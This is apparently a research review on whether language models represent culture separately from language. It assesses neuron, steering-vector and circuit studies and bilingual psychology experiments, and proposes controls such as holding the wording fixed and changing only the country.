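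The mix of genres in MUREL also differs between cultures. Its sources include German fairy tales and classical Chinese poems, so a neuron that responds to fairy tales in any language could be mistaken for one specific to German culture. MUREL also counts dialects as part of culture, and its sources include Swiss German. A neuron that recognizes Swiss German word forms could easily remain after the subtraction, even though word forms are a matter of encoding and the dialect's speakers do not live in Germany.

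The ablation experiment does not remove these doubts, because the new texts also came from MUREL, in the same languages and much the same genres. Switching off a neuron for Persian verb endings would also raise perplexity on Persian dialogue. The random neurons control for the number of neurons switched off, but they cannot show whether the selected neurons contribute cultural content or grammar.

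To measure how much the change of text matters, one could repeat the subtraction with MUREL replaced by a second ordinary collection in the same six languages, such as news reports on the same international events. If 40% of the neurons selected on the news reports were missing from the Wikipedia list, a survival rate of 56.7% would be much less impressive. This baseline would serve the same purpose as the cosine between repeated extractions of a concept direction.

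Separating the Persian language from Iranian culture would require texts that have one without the other, such as English texts about Iran and Persian texts about Denmark. Of these, a neuron for Iranian culture should be active only on the English texts, and a neuron for the Persian language only on the Persian texts. German texts from Germany and Austria would also help, because a difference in a neuron's activity between them could not come from the language itself, although it could still come from local vocabulary.

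### A failed replication

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 12B with the published code. The subtraction removed most of the culture neurons for four of the six languages.

| Language of the texts | Culture neurons | Left after subtraction | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
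| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Overall, about half of the neurons survived, close to the original average of 56.7%, but two-thirds of those were for Chinese. A total or an average can therefore make culture look separable in general even when very few neurons remain for Danish or German.

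The ablation results differed more. Ablating either the language neurons or the full sets of culture neurons raised perplexity most on texts in the matching language, as in the original study. Ablating the pure culture neurons had little effect on any of the texts. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons selected on MUREL are really language neurons.

Another test used multiple-choice questions about local knowledge and etiquette, all in English. Switching off any of the three sets of neurons didn't change the scores much. This test is closer to what the view requires, since the questions are about places like Iran or China but aren't in Persian or Chinese. If the Persian set held knowledge of Iran that the model uses in every language, switching it off should have made the English answers about Iran worse.

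The replication is not exact. Namazifard and Galke used the base version of Gemma 3 12B, which has only had pretraining, while Yamamoto and colleagues used the version tuned to follow instructions. Settings such as input length may also have differed. Namazifard and Galke also did not repeat the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, the source of the 76.3% figure. Their results weaken the case for these particular neurons more than the case for culture neurons in general, because they did find neurons that models need for cultural questions when they used a different method within English alone.

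### Stating the country

Veselovsky and colleagues started from a model's answers. When asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, the usual color there. The model could give the answer that fits Japan, but asking in Japanese was not enough to get it.

To measure how often this happens, they varied the prompt language and whether the prompt stated where the user lives. For Turkey, the four combinations are:

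| Prompt language | No country stated | Country stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | question in English | "I live in Turkey" and the question, in English |
| Turkish | question in Turkish | the same statement and question, in Turkish |

They did the same for Russia, France and Bangladesh, and compared English prompts with and without a statement that the user lives in the United States. The benchmark has 11,974 items, counting both orders of the answer options. Each question offers one American answer and one local answer. Some ask which of two names the user is likely to have, such as Sergey or Bill, or which of two cities the user is likely to live in. Others concern food, customs and laws. One asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey.

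Veselovsky and colleagues call an answer implicitly localized if the model chooses the local option from the language of the prompt alone, and explicitly localized if the prompt also states the country. They define the gap between the two as

gap = P(local answer | stated country + English question) − P(local answer | translated question)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The gap was 37 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and 20 in Llama 3.1 70B. It was 35 points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 in Gemma 2 27B. Across most models and languages it exceeded 10 points, and it reached 68 for Bengali in Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual.

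The English prompts that name Turkey are good evidence for the cultural view. They break the usual pairing of language and country, and the models still gave culturally Turkish answers much of the time. The models can therefore use information about Turkey when prompted in English, not only in Turkish.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the prompts it compares differ both in language and in whether they state a country. A model that understands Bengali poorly would have a large gap even if it always recognized that a Bengali speaker might live in Bangladesh. Comparing the two Bengali prompts would remove this problem.

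Failing to localize is not always a mistake, either. When the prompt stated no country, GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which is reasonable given so little information. The models also chose the American option more often when an English prompt stated that the user lived in the United States than when it stated no country. The same problem should arise in experiments that use English prompts to represent the United States, since the models do not treat every English speaker as an American.

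Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single word, rather than a full sentence, was enough to localize the answers. They started the prompt with the name of a local dish, currency, city or object, chosen at random. For Turkey, the words were baklava, lira, Istanbul and nazar, an amulet against the evil eye. The gap shrank greatly in every model and language. The word "lira" thus seems to make a model more likely to answer as if the user is in Turkey than a whole question in Turkish does.

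Some of this improvement could come from word association. Istanbul is also one of the possible answers to the city questions, so the added word could occasionally have supplied the answer. The result would be more convincing if it held for each type of question separately, especially for customs and laws that have no obvious connection to the added word.

### Copying and steering the local answer

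Veselovsky and colleagues used activation patching to find where Gemma 2 9B selects a local answer. In one experiment, they gave the model an English question with the options "1. George" and "2. Sergey", which it normally answers with George, and a Russian translation with the options labeled A and B. They then copied the activation at the last token of the Russian prompt into the same position in the English prompt, one layer at a time.

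The change of labels distinguishes two outcomes. If the model answers "B", the copied activation already contains the answer to the Russian prompt. If it answers "2", the activation has changed the model's choice, but the model is still choosing from the options in the English prompt. Copying at early layers had little effect, and copying at late layers produced the letters. The numbered local answer became much more likely from about layer 23 and less likely again at about layer 30.

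In a second experiment, both prompts were in the same language, such as Russian, but only one stated where the user lives. Copying from that prompt into the other had a stronger effect than copying from Russian into English, and both effects occurred in the same range of layers. Veselovsky and colleagues take the shared range as a sign that both kinds of localization use the same mechanism.

That is possible, but these layers might also be where the model selects answers to multiple-choice questions of any kind. And if the translated options keep their order, the activation could encode "the second option" rather than "the Russian name". A control with non-cultural questions and a version with reordered options would address these concerns.

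The steering experiments are less open to the second concern, because the researchers removed the numbers and had the model write out its answer. They took the average last-token activation for prompts that state a country and subtracted the average for the same prompts without the country. Both sets of prompts are in the same language, so the language shift cancels. They added the resulting vector at a single layer while Gemma 2 9B generated its answer.

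Vectors extracted from English prompts made answers more local in the other languages too, mostly when the researchers added them between layers 19 and 28. Subtracting them made the answers more American. The vectors also worked across different kinds of questions. In the April 2025 preprint, a vector extracted only from questions about names raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43% to 67%. Stating the country raised it to 100%.

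The gains were much smaller on questions from CulturalBench, an existing test of knowledge about cultural practices. Even a vector extracted from all four sets of questions raised the share from 75% to only 77%, compared with 86% when the prompt stated the country. That is about a sixth of the gain from stating the country, whereas for cities the vector achieved nearly two-thirds of it. These vectors may convey an association with a place better than knowledge of what people do there. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best results on the questions for which they had extracted each vector.

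Veselovsky and colleagues also tried a vector for the change of language, made by subtracting the English versions of prompts from translations that the model had answered locally. Averaged over the five countries, this vector raised the share of local answers from 56% to 64%, while the vector for stating the country raised it to 72%. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* reports similar difficulty with language vectors in a system entered in a competition on cultural questions. The gains were modest and varied by layer and by pairing of language and region, and some settings lowered accuracy.

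 The gains in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) also depended on whether the prompt itself mentioned the culture.

Results for longer texts are mixed. Veselovsky and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write stories, recipes and letters, and used GPT-4o to compare them. GPT-4o rated the steered texts as more faithful to the local culture than texts from prompts that named the country, except in Turkish, and as less stereotyped, except in French. *YaPO* (2026), which compares several steering methods on explicit and implicit prompts, is less favorable to averaged vectors. It suggests that they may be adequate for short answers but harm longer texts and widen the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

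A few published examples show how imprecise the vectors can be. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the French vector produced the cancan and the Russian one the khorovod, a Russian circle dance. But the Turkish vector produced the dabke, described in the model's output as a dance from Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. The vector for Bangladesh produced a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. The English prompt cannot explain these differences, so each vector must carry some information about a region, though not always about the right country.

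Even a perfectly accurate country vector would not show whether Turkey changes the model's concept of fairness, because the vector describes a change in the average state m, and the concept direction v could stay the same. Testing this requires extracting the fairness direction twice in the same language, with and without the country, and comparing the two.

### Cultural content or an instruction to answer locally

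The most surprising result is that a vector can help with a country it contains no information about. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the vectors for four countries and added the result to prompts in the language of the fifth. When they added the average for Bangladesh, France, Russia and the United States to Turkish prompts, the share of Turkish answers rose from 56% to 68%.

Because the test offered only two options, one of them always American, the shared vector might simply represent "choose the answer that isn't American". The test's settings give this reading some support, since to get more American answers from English prompts, the researchers had to subtract the vector instead of adding it. They therefore ran another test with five options, one from each country.

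| Country | No country stated | Shared vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 42% | 54% | 72% | 86% |
| France | 23% | 29% | 31% | 86% |
| Russia | 29% | 57% | 54% | 91% |
| Turkey | 29% | 44% | 53% | 84% |
| United States | 22% | 37% | 60% | 85% |

The last row is the most informative because adding the average of the four other countries' vectors to English prompts made American answers more common, when a vector that meant "not American" should have made them rarer. Still, the improvement for France was small, and in every case the shared vector was much less effective than stating the country. Veselovsky and colleagues describe the evidence for it as preliminary.

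Namazifard and Galke found no pure culture neurons common to all six cultures, which appears to conflict with the shared vector. But their entropy score almost guarantees that result. A neuron that is equally active for every culture has the highest possible entropy, so their method discards it before the search begins.

If the shared vector works as the five-option test suggests, it is better described as an instruction than as cultural content. It makes Turkish answers more likely when the prompt is in Turkish and Russian answers more likely when the prompt is in Russian, so it cannot itself contain the fact that people in Turkey drink rakı. That knowledge must be elsewhere in the model. The prompt language determines which country's knowledge applies, and the vector only makes the model more likely to use it. The model could still have a separate representation of culture, but the vector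 would be only a way of reaching that representation.

The country vectors are harder to classify because they do specify a region. The vector for Turkey might contain some of the country's norms and practices, or it might work like the word "Turkey", with later layers retrieving that information. The small gain on CulturalBench fits the second possibility somewhat better, because a vector that only identifies a country would help most where the model already strongly associates that country with the answer.

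Yamamoto and colleagues asked a similar question about the neurons they had found within English. A neuron that makes the model take culture into account should contribute to most cultural questions. Their highest-scoring neuron for culture in general contributed to the correct answer on only 29% of the questions, and the highest-scoring neuron for Iran did so on 38% of the questions about Iran. They concluded that the neurons hold particular pieces of knowledge. This does not contradict the steering results, because a model could have both a general signal to answer locally and many neurons that hold the local facts.

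The shared vector's dependence on language is also open to two interpretations. The vector could make the model use whatever local context the prompt provides, or answer as a typical speaker of the prompt language would. Both interpretations predict the same answers as long as Turkish is always paired with Turkey. Adding the vector to a Turkish prompt from someone who lives in France would distinguish them. The answers should become more French under the first interpretation and more Turkish under the second.

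## The view that the two cannot be fully separated

Attributing (0, 4, 3) to Hindi, to India or partly to each assumes that the vector has a part due to the language and a part due to the culture, even if an experiment cannot find them. Some researchers doubt that such a division always exists. How a community's language works is part of its culture, so removing the language from a concept direction would also remove that part of the culture, and "culture minus language" has no clear meaning for it.

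### Culture in grammar and vocabulary

Politeness is the clearest case. Korean has honorifics, word forms that reflect the relative status of the people involved. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give the example of a chatbot that tells a Korean user "Good question!" in Korean. The sentence is grammatical but awkward because it follows English habits of conversation.

A politeness direction extracted from Korean text would probably depend heavily on honorifics. Honorifics belong to encoding because they are grammar, but they also express a norm about how to treat a superior, which is cultural content. Removing everything that depends on them would leave a direction that no longer represents politeness as Koreans practice it.

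*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank et al., 2022) collects similar cases from other languages. Levels of formality in Japanese reflect social hierarchy. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, which would sound rude in English, where people use a question instead. Languages also categorize relatives differently, and even cups and mugs. Native speakers chose the concepts for one dataset, and about a quarter of the concepts from a sample of non-Western cultures had no match in WordNet, a large database of English word meanings.

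A crossed design could therefore estimate the language part, a(l), but could not determine how much of it is cultural, even with more data.

Much of culture does not depend on grammar in this way. Oh and colleagues also mention that Korean professionals often begin an email to a superior with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather. A Korean employee could do the same in English, so this custom can be separated from the language.

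### Proxies for culture

In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers' datasets served as proxies for it, some demographic, such as country, language or religion, and others semantic, such as food, kinship or values. Of 90 papers, 37 used geographic region, 35 used language and 17 used both.

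Adilazuarda and colleagues consider proxies for culture a sensible strategy but want researchers to state which facet of culture their data represent. This matters for interpreting activations because the neurons that store a model's knowledge of Indonesian food, for example, may not be the ones its concept of fairness depends on. In their survey, they found no study of culture that examined a model's internal states. Later studies of neurons and steering vectors have examined them, but with the same kinds of proxies.

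Language is an unreliable proxy for culture because languages and cultures do not match one to one. Hershcovich and colleagues call the two intertwined but not interchangeable. English speakers do not share a single worldview, while the Nordic countries have a relatively homogeneous culture and several languages. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, make the same argument with a medical question in Spanish, which could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. They explain that researchers still use language as a proxy because every prompt already has one, whereas someone has to add information about the health system or local guidelines.

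Luxembourg shows that holding the country fixed doesn't isolate the effect of language. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a country with three official languages (Luxembourgish, French and German), many foreign residents and many workers who cross the border every day. French is the only language of the law, Luxembourgish is dominant in families, and Portuguese is central in many immigrant homes. Knowing which language to use with whom is part of the local culture.

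A fairness direction might differ between French and Luxembourgish prompts about Luxembourg because the French prompts evoke courts and offices and the Luxembourgish ones evoke family life. The difference would then reflect different situations within one culture. Plum and colleagues propose a matrix of countries and languages that also records how important each language is in each area of life, but they have not yet run the evaluation.

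### What a country label averages over

Country is the usual alternative to language as a proxy for culture, but it is also a rough one. *InsideOut* (2025), which compares ten countries, defends the choice mainly as common practice in social science and AI research. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) tested that practice in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* They argue that a country can represent a culture only if its residents have similar values that differ from those of people elsewhere.

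Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural values, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. About 80% of the variation was within countries. Each data point was the average of a surveyed group, so individuals probably vary even more.

To see what this means for a country label, pick two countries at random and one group at random from each. Let b be the share of variation between countries and w the share within them. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the chance that the group from the higher-scoring country has the higher score is

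P = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(√(b/w))

With b = 0.2 and w = 0.8, P is about 65%, compared with 50% if the countries did not differ. Hofstede reported that country accounted for only 4.2% of the variation in individual survey responses, which gives a P of about 57%, although single responses are also noisy.

The name "India" in a prompt covers many groups with different values. If the model's fairness direction moved one way for one caste or region and the opposite way for another, the direction for India as a whole might hardly move. A researcher could then conclude that culture had no effect when the model represented two effects that cancelled out.

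Models may also represent countries as more alike than they are. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* compared four models with survey data on 150 scenarios. After a correction for sampling noise in the survey, the models' estimates showed 47% to 54% as much variation between societies as the survey responses did. A small country effect in a model is therefore weak evidence that the cultures are similar.

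However, Taras and colleagues studied only values. They note that country may be the best available proxy for customs, artifacts and language. An experiment on gift-giving may therefore have more reason to use country labels than one on individualism.

### Experiments with bilingual people

Psychologists faced this problem long before language model researchers did. They often tested Americans in English and Chinese people in Chinese, so any difference between the groups could come from culture or from the language of the test. In *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004) tried to separate the two by testing bilingual people.

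Ji and colleagues asked participants which two of three words were most closely related. Given "monkey", "panda" and "banana", participants could pair the two animals by category, or pair the monkey with the banana by relationship, because monkeys eat bananas. Earlier research had suggested that Americans prefer categories and Chinese people prefer relationships. The first study had 43 European Americans, 119 students in Beijing, and 131 students at the University of Michigan from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. The researchers randomly assigned the Chinese students to be tested in Chinese or English.

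The scores below are the number of relational choices minus the number of categorical ones, over ten sets of words.

| Group | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| Mainland Chinese in the United States | 4.64 | −0.50 or −0.73 |
| Hong Kong Chinese in the United States | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| Singapore Chinese in the United States | 1.38 | −0.38 |
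| European Americans | not tested | below zero |

Among participants tested in English in the United States, the Chinese groups still chose relationships more often than the European Americans did, a difference that the language of the test cannot explain. But language also mattered for the mainland students, who chose relationships more often in Chinese than in English. It made no significant difference for the students from Hong Kong and Singapore.

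A second study tested 59 students in Hong Kong and 57 in Beijing in both languages, about two weeks apart. Unlike the first study's, its word sets had equal numbers of relational and categorical pairs. Language again had a strong effect in Beijing and none in Hong Kong.

If the structure of Chinese made people think in relationships, it should have affected the Hong Kong students too. Ji and colleagues instead point to how each group learned English. Children in Hong Kong typically start at about three and grow up using both languages, while mainland students start later and seldom use English outside class. For the mainland students, English may have cued a Western way of thinking. If so, part of the language effect the experiment measured was cultural. By analogy, a prompt language should be a strong cultural cue for a model only if most of the model's training text in that language came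 from one culture.

The study by Ji and colleagues had no neutral condition. The gap between Americans and mainland Chinese was largest when each group was tested in its native language. The researchers say that testing this way may exaggerate the cultural difference, but that testing everyone in English may hide part of it. They think that language and culture perhaps cannot be completely separated, but that studying bilingual participants can separate them substantially. They could not find enough Americans who read Chinese, so they could not measure how the test language would affect Americans.

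The effects may also be small. In *Scope of linguistic influence*, Saalbach and Imai compared Chinese and German speakers on several tasks. They found some effects of language and culture, but these were very small compared with the importance both groups gave to categories and relationships.

Three other studies, by Luna, Ringberg and Peracchio (2008), found that changing the language activated different ideas about identity in bilingual people with two cultures. Language Log's *Language and personality* objects that the participants were all Hispanic-American women in Milwaukee, and that their answers about traits such as self-sufficiency did not change much.

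Attempts to activate a culture without changing the language have had mixed results. In a 1997 experiment, Hong Kong students saw either American icons, such as Mickey Mouse, or Chinese ones, such as the Great Wall. They then judged why one fish was swimming ahead of a group, using a 12-point scale. Higher scores meant more confidence that the fish was leading the others than that they were chasing it. The average score was 7.22 after the American pictures and 6.28 after the Chinese ones.

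Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) failed to reproduce this effect in six preregistered experiments with 2,671 participants in total (*Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*). In the first experiment, the averages were 8.83 and 8.66. Hong Kong has changed greatly since 1997, so the original result could have been correct at the time. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* reports that young mainlanders now have two cultures. The failed replications varied pictures, not the language of the test, so they do not directly contradict Ji and colleagues, but they make it less safe to assume that any cultural cue will change how bilingual people reason.

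### Directions for emotional words

A recent study of words, *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki, 2026), is closer to the experiments on concept directions. It used existing ratings of Polish, English and French words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how stirring it is) and, except in French, dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). Rather than a language model's activations, the researchers used word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector, and chose embeddings already aligned across the three languages. They found the direction in each language that best predicted each rating and compared the directions by cosine similarity.

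| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Polish | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| English and French | 0.69 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish and French | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.74 | no French ratings |

These are 95% intervals around the measured cosines. Noise may explain some of the lower agreement with French, because the analysis used only 993 French words, compared with 3,584 Polish and 13,541 English. Noise is less likely to explain the low agreement on dominance between English and Polish, since the same two word lists agreed well on valence.

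Sikora and colleagues then looked for the words closest to each difference between directions. For dominance, the words on the Polish side were about monarchs, warlords and terrorists, while those on the English side were about kitchens, meals and reports. This contrast may not be cultural, because other groups of words consisted of Polish towns, North American place names and surnames from Quebec, which probably reflect the text used to train the embeddings. The surnames also suggest that the French vectors do not represent France alone.

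The authors write that the word groups alone do not show that the differences have a cultural or psychological source. The choice of rated words, the subjects and style of the training text, word frequency and imperfect alignment could all contribute. The authors recommend follow-up studies with matched words, bilingual raters and controlled collections of text. Such studies would rule out several of the alternatives, but a difference in how Polish itself expresses authority could still belong to both language and culture.

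### A narrower question

Researchers can still learn something about culture without defining it apart from language by testing whether a concept direction changes when the target country changes but the wording stays the same. For example, they could take English sentences about fair and unfair ways to divide an inheritance, set them once in India and once in the United States, and extract a direction from each version. Hindi grammar and translation errors could not explain a difference between the two directions.

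The answer would describe only how the model responds to a country, which falls short of measuring Indian culture. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* accepts a similar limit, stating that it measures how models respond to linguistic and geographic signals, not what people from a culture want or believe.

This question suits customs and rules that people can describe in any language, such as how to open a business email or when to screen for a disease. Bui and colleagues distinguish medical facts that should hold everywhere, such as how a drug works, from guidance that can vary. American osteoporosis guidelines, for instance, use a fracture-risk tool with about ten variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. The facts that should hold everywhere could serve as a control. If naming a country changed the direction that distinguishes correct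 from incorrect statements about drugs as much as it changed the corresponding direction for guidelines, the change would probably not reflect local practice.

Fairness is harder to test because people within a country may disagree about what is fair. The wording can stay the same, but a label for a region, class or profession may be more informative than one for a country. Holding the wording fixed does not suit honorifics, kinship terms or idioms, because their meaning depends on the wording. For politeness, an English prompt can test whether a model expects a Korean employee to mention the weather before making a request, but not how it represents the verb forms the employee would use in Korean.

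## One language spoken in several countries

A researcher can change the target country without changing the language by using a language that several countries share. English is the main language of the United States and an official language of India and Nigeria, and people write standard Arabic from Morocco to Oman. A same-language contrast compares such countries while holding the prompt language fixed. If a researcher extracts a fairness direction for India and another for the United States, both in English, the earlier formula gives their difference as

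v(English, India) − v(English, US) = b(India) − b(US) + i(English, India) − i(English, US) + noise

The shared part and the language part appear in both directions, so subtracting one direction from the other cancels them. This leaves the difference between the countries as the model represents it in English. The model may represent that difference differently in Hindi, because the interaction does not cancel.

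This works only if both directions come from the same English, as they do when the researcher takes one set of sentences and changes only the country. If Indian and American writers supply the sentences, their vocabulary, spelling and grammar will differ, and those differences will remain in the result. The problem is worse in Arabic, because people across the Arab world use Modern Standard Arabic for formal writing but speak dialects that vary widely between and within countries.

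### Comparing circuits across seven countries

Cho and colleagues examined how the computations inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, change with the language of a question and the country it is about. They chose three pairs of countries that share a language (South and North Korea, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico), plus China. They counted each country's usage as a separate language, so British and American English were two languages. They took 50 questions from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge from many countries, and used GPT-4o to turn each one into an unfinished statement, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is", and to produce a version in each language. Combining the seven languages with the seven countries gave 49 sets of questions.

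To trace the computations, they used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate part of each layer with a large number of features, ideally ones that a person can interpret. For each set of questions, they built a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges have weights showing how much one feature contributes to another. They scaled the weights in each circuit to sum to 1 and compared circuits by weighted Jaccard similarity:

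J = Σ min(w, w′) / Σ max(w, w′)

Here w and w′ are the weights of the same edge in the two circuits, with a weight of zero if the edge is missing from a circuit. J ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. Each circuit's weights sum to 1, so if two circuits share a fraction k of their weight, the numerator is k and the denominator is 2 − k, which gives k = 2J / (1 + J). A J of 0.02 means that the circuits share about 4% of their weight, and a J of 0.60 means that they share 75%.

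| What changes | What stays fixed | Overlap (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Language, between any two of Korean, English, Spanish and Chinese | Target country | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| US English to UK English | Target country | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Spanish of Spain to Spanish of Mexico | Target country | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| South Korean to North Korean usage | Target country | 0.06 to 0.38 |
| Target country, between any two of the seven | Language | 0.04 to 0.60 |

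Cho and colleagues conclude that the language of a question affects the model's internal path more than the target country does, and that the model stores cultural understanding mainly in language-dependent paths. The first conclusion is clear, since even the lowest path overlap between two countries is higher than the highest overlap between two languages.

However, changing the language replaces every word in the statement, while changing the target country replaces only one or two. Features that respond to particular tokens could therefore account for much of the gap. The measure also magnifies small differences, because two circuits share an edge only if they share the features at both ends. If Korean and English questions shared a fifth of their features, and edges of equal weight joined features at random, only about 4% of the edges would match (0.2 × 0.2). That gives a J of 0.02, a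 typical value in these results.

Computing the overlap separately for each layer would help to show whether the result concerns culture at all, because token-level features should matter most near the input and output. It would also help to include questions without cultural content, such as how many legs a spider has. If the overlap between Korean and English were also 0.02 for these questions, the low values would not be evidence of anything specific to cultural knowledge.

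The Spanish results also show that the encoding can differ between countries that share a language. For questions about Spain, switching from the Spanish of Spain to Mexican Spanish left an overlap of 0.69. Keeping the Spanish of Spain but switching the target country to Mexico left an overlap of 0.60. A study that compared questions about Spain in the Spanish of Spain with questions about Mexico in Mexican Spanish would therefore mix two effects of similar size. The problem is smaller for British and American English because they are much closer to each other.

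### Country names as an alternative explanation

The overlaps between countries are hard to explain by culture. With Korean questions, the United States overlaps with the United Kingdom at 0.59 and with China at 0.50, but with Spain at only 0.05. In most question languages, the countries fall into distinct groups, and the groups change with the language.

| Question language | Groups with high overlap | Overlap within groups | Overlap between groups |
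|---|---|---|---|
| English (US) | South Korea, North Korea, US, UK; Spain, Mexico, China | 0.30 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Korean (South) | North Korea, US, UK, China; South Korea, Spain, Mexico | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Spanish (Spain) | South Korea, North Korea, UK; Spain, Mexico, China; US alone | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Chinese | South Korea, North Korea, UK, Spain, Mexico; US, China | 0.39 to 0.56 | 0.14 to 0.27 |

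A likely explanation is the number of words in each country's name, though this is an inference from Cho and colleagues' numbers, not something they propose. In English, "South Korea", "North Korea", "the US" and "the UK" have two words each, while "Spain", "Mexico" and "China" have one. In Spanish, "Corea del Sur", "Corea del Norte" and "el Reino Unido" have three words, "Estados Unidos" has two, and "España", "México" and "China" have one. Grouping the countries by word count gives exactly the groups in the table. If the comparison treats a feature at the ninth token as different from the same feature at the tenth, a longer name will shift every later token and remove most of the overlap.

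The Korean groups match the number of syllables in the country names fairly well. The usual names for North Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and China have two syllables, and those for Spain and Mexico have three. South Korea fits only if the questions used its longer official name. The Chinese groups do not follow the number of characters, although they might follow the number of tokens.

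Country names might also explain a result that Cho and colleagues leave open, the low overlap between South and North Korean usage. The overlap is 0.36 to 0.38 for questions about North Korea, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, but only 0.06 to 0.16 for questions about South Korea, Spain and Mexico. North Koreans use the same names as South Koreans for the United States, the United Kingdom and China, but different names for South Korea, Spain and Mexico. Cho and colleagues suggest that the model's mechanisms reflect the unusual political situation of the Koreas, but politics would not explain why the overlap is lower for questions about Mexico than for questions about North Korea.

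A simple control would be to ask the English questions about "Britain" as well as "the UK". If the name causes the pattern, "Britain" should overlap strongly with Spain and only weakly with "the UK", even though most people use the two names for the same country. If knowledge of the country matters more, "Britain" and "the UK" should overlap much more with each other than either does with Spain. Until someone runs such a test, the overlaps between countries are poor evidence for or against an effect of culture, because a change of name can apparently lower the overlap to 0.04, almost as far as a change of language does.

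### Switching off neurons for Spanish-speaking countries

Interventions are less sensitive to this problem because they measure a change in the model's answers. In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to particular cultures in models that answer questions about images. They used only the English translations of questions from CVQA, a collection of photographs and multiple-choice questions from many countries.

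The researchers recorded how often each neuron was active on questions from each culture. They assigned each neuron to the culture for which it was active most often, and scored it by how much more often it was active for that culture than for the one ranked second. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, across 25 cultures, switching off the 1% of neurons with the highest scores for a culture lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points on that culture and by 0.6 points on the others.

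In a separate analysis, Zhao and colleagues compared Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico, Spain and Uruguay. Switching off a country's own neurons reduced accuracy most for Mexico, by 6.8 points (about 11 of 162 questions), followed by Chile, by 5.1 points (about 6 of 117), and Uruguay, by 2.3 points. The effect was negligible for some of the other countries.

For Chile and Uruguay, switching off the country's own neurons changed 12.0% and 11.4% of answers. Switching off neurons from another Spanish-speaking country often changed between 7.5% and 12%, compared with an average of about 4% between different cultures in the main experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model combines features common to these countries with others specific to each.

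The common features are unlikely to come from how the model encodes Spanish questions, because the questions were in English. They could still depend on Spanish place names, Spanish words for dishes, or signs in the photographs. They could also reflect similar buildings, landscapes or food. The photographs also make the country-specific part hard to interpret, because a neuron that helps with questions about Mexico might respond to a type of plant or street rather than to anything Mexicans believe or do.

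The same paper includes the reverse comparison, with six language groups within India. Switching off a group's own neurons changed accuracy by between −3.0 and +4.0 points, with the largest increase for Marathi. Each group has only 100 to 143 test questions, so a change of a few points may be due to chance. Mexico's loss is larger than any of these changes, but Uruguay's is not.

### Survey answers in English-speaking countries

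Another approach avoids differences in encoding by comparing one set of answers with several populations. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) asked models to imagine a researcher interviewing ten representative citizens about a topic, such as divorce or confidence in the press, and to summarize the ten opinions. The prompts did not name a country. For each topic, Rystrøm and colleagues calculated the share of imagined citizens in favor. They then used rank correlation across topics to measure how well these shares agreed with those in the World Values Survey and a related European survey.

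In English, all six models tested agreed more with respondents in the United States than with those in other English-speaking countries, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Nigeria, New Zealand and Singapore. The results differ slightly when broken down by country, with OpenAI's GPT-4o closest to the United States and Google's Gemma 2 models closest to Canada.

The English prompts were the same for every country, so differences in wording or tokens cannot explain why the answers matched one population better than another. But this test shows only which population the model's default answers resemble. A model might contain a great deal of information about Nigerian opinions that affects its answers only when the prompt mentions Nigeria.

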